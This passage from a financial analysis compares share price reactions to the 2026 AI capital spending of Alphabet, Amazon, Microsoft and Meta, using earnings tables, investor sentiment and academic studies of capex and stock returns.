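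Comparing Alphabet and Amazon more closely is the best way to narrow down the cause, because their spending news was so similar.

| July reports | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 capex plan against consensus | +6.5% | +6.7% |
| Cloud operating income against consensus | +26.3% | +21.5% |
| Group operating income against consensus | about 0% | +15.6% |
| Later change in analysts' 2026 capex forecasts | +7.5% | +7.7% |
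| Later change in analysts' 2026 operating income forecasts | about 0% | +5% |
| Next-day return | −7.1% | +15.3% |

Both cloud divisions earned much more than analysts had forecast. At Amazon the extra profit reached the group total, and analysts raised their forecasts for the whole company. At Alphabet it did not. (Amazon's reported earnings also included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from its stake in Anthropic, so operating income is the better measure.)

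Bill Birmingham of REX Financial told Reuters that investors now wanted "visible, near-term revenue and margin expansion" from AI spending. Alphabet's cloud division met that test at least as well as Amazon's, so his explanation works only if investors were looking at the whole company.

Even then, profit explains only part of the gap. If investors had kept paying the same multiple, a 5% rise in forecast operating income would have raised Amazon's shares by about 5%. The multiple must also have risen by almost 10%. Investors probably became more confident about the years after 2026.

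In the other July cases, shares rose when profit beat the forecast and fell when it missed. Meta missed its profit forecast by 16% and its shares fell. Microsoft's shares rose after it reported earnings of $4.74 per share against a forecast of $4.24, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026). About 27 cents of those earnings came from unusual accounting benefits, mostly a gain on Microsoft's Anthropic stake, but without them Microsoft still beat the forecast by about 5%.

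The pattern does not hold when the same companies' April reports are included. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all reported on the same evening as Alphabet and beat profit forecasts, but the next day Microsoft's shares fell 3.93% and Meta's fell 8.55%, while Amazon's rose 0.77%, according to Briefing.com.

In South's *3 of 4 Mag 7 Tech Giants Slumped on CapEx Concerns*, Nathan Peterson, a strategist at the broker Charles Schwab, explained the April falls by saying that investors had already expected good results and that guidance in line with forecasts would not impress them while capex kept rising. City AM's *Big Tech results* pointed to another difference, that Google Cloud's profitability was clearly improving whereas Meta had no cloud business to show for its spending.

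Microsoft's April and July reports support Peterson's explanation. Azure beat the company's guidance by a similar margin both times. In April, investors focused on higher capex and the shares fell. In July, Microsoft kept its spending plan unchanged, forecast faster growth than analysts expected, and had its best day in nearly 18 years. But Amazon's July report is hard to reconcile with his explanation, because Amazon gave weak guidance and raised its budget.

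The explanation that fits the most cases is that shares rise when investors raise their profit forecasts by more than enough to cover the extra spending. This is plausible, but close to a definition of what a share price should do. Investors cannot use it to predict which results will be convincing enough.

Six cases are also far too few to settle the matter. Profit surprises match the direction of the share price in all five cases where the figures above allow the comparison. A trait that had nothing to do with share prices, and that each company had or lacked on the toss of a coin, would match all five once in 32 tries. Someone who tried 20 such unrelated explanations would have a 47% chance of finding at least one perfect match:

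1 − (31 ÷ 32)²⁰ = 0.47

The real odds are worse because the cases are not independent. Three involve the same company, and another three occurred within two days of each other during a market rebound.

### How the market's mood changed from April to July

Alphabet released its April report when investors were optimistic. The S&P 500 was finishing its best month in more than five years, and both it and the Nasdaq Composite closed at record highs on 30 April. The 10-year Treasury yield was 4.39%, about 0.3 percentage points lower than on the day Alphabet's shares fell in July.

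The largest technology shares peaked in late May. Alphabet's fell in June after it announced its share sale, and again after two leading researchers left. By 22 July the Class C shares were at about $342, below their price of $347 just before the April report, so April's 10% gain had disappeared before investors saw the July results.

On the day of the July report, S&P Global (2026) wrote that investors had been critical of how much cash was going into AI without a clear return. It also said that views on Cloud's margin and Alphabet's capex "seem to be shifting".

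Doubts then spread to the companies receiving the money. The main index of American chip shares doubled in the first half of 2026 but had lost 17% in July when Wittenstein and Vlastelica wrote on 26 July. The swings were even bigger in Seoul, where two memory chip makers dominate the Kospi index. It more than doubled in six months, but by 30 July it had lost 34% in a month, according to *Microsoft’s best day in markets since 2008* (Choe, 2026).

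Chipmakers' shares fell along with those of the big technology companies, which suggests investors feared that the spending could not last. If they had feared only that the technology companies were paying too much for chips, the chipmakers should have done well. UBS estimated that capex at the hyperscalers would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, and thought this raised the risk of AI spending in 2028 falling below its 2027 level. High expectations may also have been enough to bring chip shares down after their steep rise. Samsung's shares slipped despite a record profit because analysts had hoped for more.

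Apple had avoided large AI budgets and used other companies' models, and by 26 July its shares had risen 15% that month. But its low spending did not protect it from the effects of the AI boom. On 31 July, its shares fell 7.35% after it forecast weaker revenue growth than analysts expected. Choe (2026) reported in *Stocks finish wild month with Amazon rising, Apple sinking* that Apple could not get enough components because the AI boom was using them up.

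Market sentiment changed again within days, and the American chip index rose 8.2% on 30 July. Briefing.com attributed the rise to results from Microsoft and the chip equipment maker Lam Research, and to a CNBC report that the hedge fund Situational Awareness had been forced to sell all its public investments after heavy losses on AI. Some traders thought the worst of the selling was over. If the fund had been selling for some time, its sales may have made AI shares unusually cheap in late July, which would have strengthened the rebound.

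Alphabet's shares also rose in this rebound, although the company published no new results. Its Class C shares rose 6.88% to $356.65 on 31 July. They had recovered the whole fall in six trading days and were about 4% higher than before the July report.

Amazon's and Microsoft's results probably helped, because they were evidence that customers would pay for large amounts of AI computing. That fits the idea that Alphabet's shareholders had been worried mainly about what the spending would earn, since the company's budget and free cash flow did not change between 23 and 31 July.

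Investor mood is still a weak explanation on its own, because most of the evidence that investors had turned against AI spending comes from the same falls in share prices it is meant to explain. A share's starting price doesn't fully explain the different reactions either. Microsoft's shares were down nearly 30% from their high and soared on good news, but Meta's also looked cheap and fell.

### Research on capital spending and share prices

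In *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1985), John McConnell and Chris Muscarella examined several hundred spending announcements that American companies made between 1975 and 1981. They measured each share's abnormal return over two days around the announcement.

Industrial companies' shares rose by a little over 1% on average when they raised their capex plans and fell by nearly 2% when they cut them. Investors therefore usually assumed that managers had found something worth building. Announcements by public utilities had no clear effect. This makes sense because regulators try to limit a utility's earnings to roughly its cost of capital, so a new power station should have little effect on shareholder value.

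Oil companies were a notable exception, as their shares tended to fall when they announced more spending on exploration. Michael Jensen used this result in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), an influential theoretical paper about managers who have more cash than they can invest profitably. Oil prices had risen sharply in the 1970s and left producers with huge cash flows. Jensen argued that they should have paid this money out to shareholders instead of continuing to explore, because the average return on exploration was below their cost of capital.

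Jensen defined free cash flow differently from Alphabet, as the cash left over after a company has paid for every project expected to earn at least its cost of capital. If a company produces $100 billion of operating cash flow and spends all of it on data centres, its reported free cash flow is zero. But if only $60 billion of those projects are worthwhile, its free cash flow in Jensen's sense is $40 billion, and the managers have wasted it. Alphabet's reported figure was negative, but whether it had spare cash in Jensen's sense depends on how much its data centres will earn.

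Jensen thought debt could discipline managers, because they must pay interest every year or risk bankruptcy. He had in mind companies that borrow and hand the proceeds to shareholders, for example through buybacks. Alphabet borrowed heavily in 2026, but it kept the proceeds and stopped its buybacks. Jensen also thought the threat of a hostile takeover disciplined managers, but Alphabet's managers are protected from one because its founders hold about half of the shareholder votes.

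The oil comparison is limited because the oil companies in Jensen's account kept drilling despite poor returns, whereas Alphabet was turning away cloud customers for lack of capacity and its cloud profits had tripled. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that investors do not always welcome investment by a rich and growing industry.

Sheridan Titman, John Wei and Feixue Xie looked at what happens later. In *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (2004), they compared each company's capex, as a share of its sales, with its own average over the previous three years:

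abnormal investment = capex share this year ÷ average capex share over the previous three years − 1

They sorted American companies into five groups by this measure each year and followed their shares between 1973 and 1996. The group that had increased investment most later earned about 2 percentage points a year less than the group that had increased it least, after adjusting for other characteristics that affect returns.

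Alphabet would score very high. Its capex averaged about 16% of revenue from 2023 to 2025. With $200 billion of capex and the $497.9 billion of revenue that analysts forecast for 2026, the share rises to about 40%:

40% ÷ 16% − 1 = 1.5

Alphabet was planning to invest two and a half times its usual share of revenue. The later underperformance was strongest among companies with high cash flows and little debt, as Alphabet had before its recent borrowing. The underperformance disappeared in the second half of the 1980s, when hostile takeovers were common. Titman and colleagues took both results as a sign that some managers overinvest when nobody can stop them, and that shareholders are slow to notice.

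Other economists attribute the lower returns after heavy investment to the cost of capital. Companies invest more when it is low, and a low cost of capital means a low expected return for shareholders. Lower returns would then follow even if every project was sensible.

The 1985 and 2004 results can both be true, because investors may welcome a spending plan on the day it is announced and become disappointed over the following years. Alphabet's shares followed a similar pattern between April and July, though much faster. If shareholders in July had expected the 2-point gap to last three years and priced it in at once, the shares would have fallen by about 6%, close to the fall specific to Alphabet. This calculation is generous because the 2 points separate the two most extreme groups, and an average of thousands of companies is a poor forecast for one.

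The older announcements also differ from Alphabet's in their timing. A manufacturer in the 1970s might announce a new factory separately from its earnings, so its share price would react mostly to the factory. Alphabet announces its capex together with its other results, which makes it hard to separate their effects on the share price.

Studies of AI capex face the same difficulty with far fewer companies. The four hyperscalers each report quarterly, which gives only 16 cases a year. In April all four reported on the same evening, and their shares reacted to one another's news as well as their own.

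## Did later results bear out the worry?

Alphabet's third-quarter results, published on 28 October 2026, bore out the worry about cash but not the one about cloud profits. Cloud revenue more than doubled and the cloud margin widened. Free cash flow was even more negative than in the second quarter, and search advertising, a minor concern in July, slowed sharply. The next day the shares had their worst day since Google went public in 2004.

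### The shares after 23 July

The Class C shares had regained all of July's loss by the end of that month, and in mid-October both classes were still close to their pre-report price of about $342. *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Up 3.2%* (Bannon, 2026) reports that the Class A shares closed at $338.50 on 11 September and traded at $349.39 during the next session. By 16 October the Class A shares were at $340.59, according to *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Stock Jumps 1.1%* (Wallace, 2026).

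The S&P 500 set a record in October, while Alphabet's Class A shares were still 17% below their high of $408.61. The Class C shares then fell 5.7% in three days before the results came out, based on the 19 October close in Walen's *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOG) Stock Falls 1.1%* (2026) and the 22 October close in Bannon's *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOG) Stock Falls 1.1%* (2026).

| Date | Share class | Closing price | Change since 22 July |
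|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A | $342.09 | – |
| 23 July | A | $317.69 | −7.1% |
| 31 July | C | $356.65 | +4.3% |
| 11 September | A | $338.50 | −1.0% |
| 16 October | A | $340.59 | −0.4% |
| 22 October | C | $320.76 | −6.2% |
| 28 October | A | $324.89 | −5.0% |
| 29 October | A | about $284 | −17.0% |

The last price is calculated from the 12.6% fall reported in Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Alphabet's market value dropped from $3.97 trillion to $3.46 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). That loss of about $510 billion was far bigger than July's record loss of $294 billion.

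Other sources give different figures for the reaction. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported a drop of more than 11%, but that was in late trading on 28 October. FN2's *Alphabet Inc. earnings overview* lists a gain of 1.6%. FN2 follows the Class C shares, and this is almost certainly their gain in the 28 October session, which closed before Alphabet released its results. The Class A shares rose 1.34% in that session, as 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) reports. For July, FN2 lists the fall on the day after the report, so its two figures aren't comparable.

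The market explains almost none of Alphabet's fall in October. The S&P 500 lost 0.3% that day, though four out of five companies in the index rose. With the same beta of 1.23 as before, Alphabet's abnormal return was −12.2%, more than twice July's. Oil prices and Treasury yields, the outside pressures in July, both fell that day, so they don't explain the drop either.

The shares climbed back to around $300 in November, according to *Alphabet Aktie* (2026), a German market report. Another, *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026), attributes a jump of about 7% on 30 November to Google gaining ground in AI. A 7% rise from $300 would have taken the shares to about $321, still 6% below their price before the July report. The Class C shares then lost 2.7% on 2 December.

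### July's fears and hopes against the third quarter

| Measure | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue growth | 82% | 103% |
| Cloud operating margin | 35.6% | 36.2% |
| Search revenue growth | 17% | 12% |
| Operating margin, whole company | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| Operating cash flow | $39.1 billion | $42.3 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $44.9 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$5.9 billion | −$9.1 billion |
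| Long-term debt | $98.2 billion | $125.1 billion |
| Revenue backlog, whole company | $519.5 billion | $567.7 billion |

Rented capacity did not squeeze Cloud's margin the way Alphabet had warned it would. Before the July report, analysts had forecast a third-quarter margin of 31.2%, and the revisions Kataria collected afterwards imply about 33%. The actual margin was higher than in the second quarter, even though TPU systems, which probably have lower margins than ordinary cloud services, made up a larger share of revenue.

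The worry may still prove right, because Google began paying SpaceX the full $920 million a month in October, after the third quarter ended. If Cloud had paid that rate throughout the quarter and resold the capacity at cost, its margin would have been about 33%, or 27% if it had earned nothing from the capacity. Google was already paying a reduced rate, so these figures somewhat overstate how much further the margin could fall.

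Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the third quarter, more than even the 93% that Justin Post of Bank of America had forecast in July. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, Haranas (2026) quotes Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, calling TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" and growth without them "very, very strong", but Kurian gave no figure. Growth without TPU systems was just under 75% in the second quarter. It would have slowed in the third only if Alphabet had sold more than $4.3 billion of the systems, over four times Doug Anmuth's estimate for the second quarter, so the rest of Cloud was probably still speeding up.

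It is harder to tell how well the backlog was turning into revenue. Cloud's revenue of $30.7 billion was close to the $32 billion a quarter that existing contracts were due to bring in over two years, but some of it came from customers who had no long contract or had used more than they promised. Alphabet's total backlog grew by $48 billion, and Rijo found that it includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. If Crux signed during the quarter, it accounts for over a third of the increase, and the July complaint about circular revenue applies here too.

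Later results bore out the worry about cash. In July, Alphabet's defenders had taken comfort from its rising operating cash flow, but in the third quarter it fell about 13% from roughly $48.5 billion a year earlier. The $5.2 billion Android fine accounts for most of the decline, but operating cash flow would have fallen slightly even without it. Free cash flow for the previous twelve months dropped from $53.3 billion as of June to $19.7 billion as of September.

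The fourth quarter was likely to be worse. Alphabet had spent $132 billion on capex in nine months and kept its full-year forecast at $195–205 billion, which left $63–73 billion for the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow only matched the $52 billion of late 2025, free cash flow would be about −$16 billion at the midpoint of that spending range. That would bring the second-half shortfall to $25 billion, just above the range of $3–24 billion calculated from July's figures.

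Operating cash flow still covered 82% of capex, so Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quotes, went too far in saying Alphabet was now funding its AI build-out "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". But long-term debt rose by $27 billion in three months. According to Rijo, guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment reached $98.5 billion, nearly double June's figure, and leases that had not yet started grew from $85.2 billion to $130.5 billion.

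### Were investors reacting to search, cash flow or spending?

Spending seems the least likely of the three possible causes of October's fall. Alphabet left its 2026 spending range unchanged and had said since April that 2027 would bring a large increase. Negative free cash flow was not new either, although the amount was larger.

The slowdown in search was new. Revenue from Google Search and related advertising grew 12%, down from 19% at the start of the year and below the 15% analysts expected. Ygal Arounian of Wedbush thought this outweighed everything else in Alphabet's report, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Big Alphabet Miss*. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said Cloud had performed well and "the problem is everything else".

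The accounts support Wagner. Cloud's operating income rose by $2.3 billion from the second quarter, but operating income in the rest of the company fell by about $2.5 billion, from $32.0 billion to $29.5 billion. A $1.0 billion charge for two fines under the Digital Markets Act, a European Union competition law for large online platforms, explains part of the decline. In October's results, the decline more than offset Cloud's gain, whereas in July weak profit outside Cloud had offset only the amount by which Cloud beat forecasts.

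Adjusted earnings were $2.67 a share, 11% below the $3.00 analysts expected. Without investment gains and losses in either year, earnings rose by roughly a fifth from a year earlier. Kiplinger describes them as down 7%, which is misleading because the $2.67 leaves out an $8.7 billion loss on Alphabet's investments, while the $2.87 for 2025 includes a $10.7 billion gain.

Goldman Sachs lowered its forecast for 2027 earnings by only about 3%. If investors shared that forecast, they must also have cut the earnings multiple by about 10%. A likely reason is the worry, described in *뉴욕증시, AI 수익성 우려에 하락...알파벳 시총 670조원 증발* (정, 2026), that AI answers will make Google's search advertising less profitable. If investors had instead expected the 11% shortfall to last and kept the same multiple, the shares would have fallen by 11%, which is most of the drop.

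Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, blamed the slowdown in search growth first on exchange rates, then on differences between industries and the lower advertising revenue from AI Mode. Exchange rates can't explain much of the five-point slowdown, because they added only about one percentage point to Alphabet's growth in the second quarter and made almost no difference in the third.

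The click figures also suggest a cause other than exchange rates, which change what a click costs in dollars but not how many people click. Rijo reports that the average price per click rose 4% both in the third quarter and over the first nine months, while the number of clicks grew 8% in the quarter and 11% over the nine months. Yet Pichai said that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Clicks on ads were not keeping up with searches, as one would expect if AI answers leave people fewer reasons to click. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the count also covers ads in Gmail, Maps and the app store, and the growth was measured against a strong quarter in 2025.

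Worries about search and cash flow are hard to separate because advertising pays for most of the data centres. If advertising slows, Alphabet has to borrow more or build less, which makes the same capex plan riskier than it was in July.

Amazon's results a day later fit the idea that investors were judging whole companies, not just their cloud divisions. AWS grew 39.3%, faster than in July, but Amazon's revenue and earnings missed forecasts and its shares fell as much as 9% in late trading, 정 reports. Its free cash flow over twelve months had also fallen to −$42.4 billion, so investors may also have been reacting to that. Microsoft's shares edged lower on 29 October despite 48% growth at Azure, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026).

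### Who expects $300 billion of capex in 2027?

The figure probably comes from analysts. Gerut names no source for it and mentions it alongside Alphabet's confirmation of its 2026 range, so it looks like the company's own forecast. But *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Ashkenazi said only that capex would "increase significantly" in 2027 and that she would explain further with the fourth-quarter results, which FN2 lists for 3 February 2027.

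If $300 billion was the new consensus, analysts had raised their average forecast by about $35 billion since July, but it was still well below the $350–375 billion that Goldman Sachs, Guggenheim and Morgan Stanley had forecast. Alphabet's operating cash flow over the twelve months to September was about $180 billion. It would have to grow by two thirds to cover $300 billion, and borrowing the difference had become more expensive. The 10-year Treasury yield was 5.05% on the day of the October report and had topped 5.30% earlier that month, its highest since 2002, according to Fortune.

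### Why October cannot settle whether July's price was right

A share price combines many possible futures, weighted by how likely investors think they are. Morgan Stanley's best and worst cases for Alphabet in July, $450 and $225 a share, give a simple illustration. If those were the only two possibilities, and ignoring the return that shareholders want for waiting, each price would correspond to a particular chance of the best case:

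chance of the best case = (price − $225) ÷ ($450 − $225)

| Closing price | Implied chance of the best case |
|---|---|
| $342.09 on 22 July | 52% |
| $317.69 on 23 July | 41% |
| about $284 on 29 October | 26% |

In this example, the whole July fall comes from investors lowering their estimate of the chance of success from 52% to 41%. One later quarter cannot show which estimate was better, because a good or bad quarter would be plausible under either. The servers Alphabet bought in 2026 have to earn money until about 2032, and by October many of them had barely started.

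Investors in October also knew things that nobody could have known in July. Search had slowed, and the 10-year Treasury yield was 0.35 points higher than on 23 July. In the earlier Gordon growth example, where the required return is 4 points above the growth rate, adding 0.35 points to it lowers a share's value by 8%. That could have happened even if July's investors had judged the data centres perfectly. (The S&P 500 set its October record in spite of higher rates, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for Alphabet's decline.)

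The later share price doesn't settle whether the worry was justified either, because the answer depends on the date chosen. Class C shares rose 12% between the close on 23 July and 31 July, which would suggest that the fall was an overreaction. But Class A shares bought the same day had lost 11% by 29 October, which would suggest that the fall was too small.
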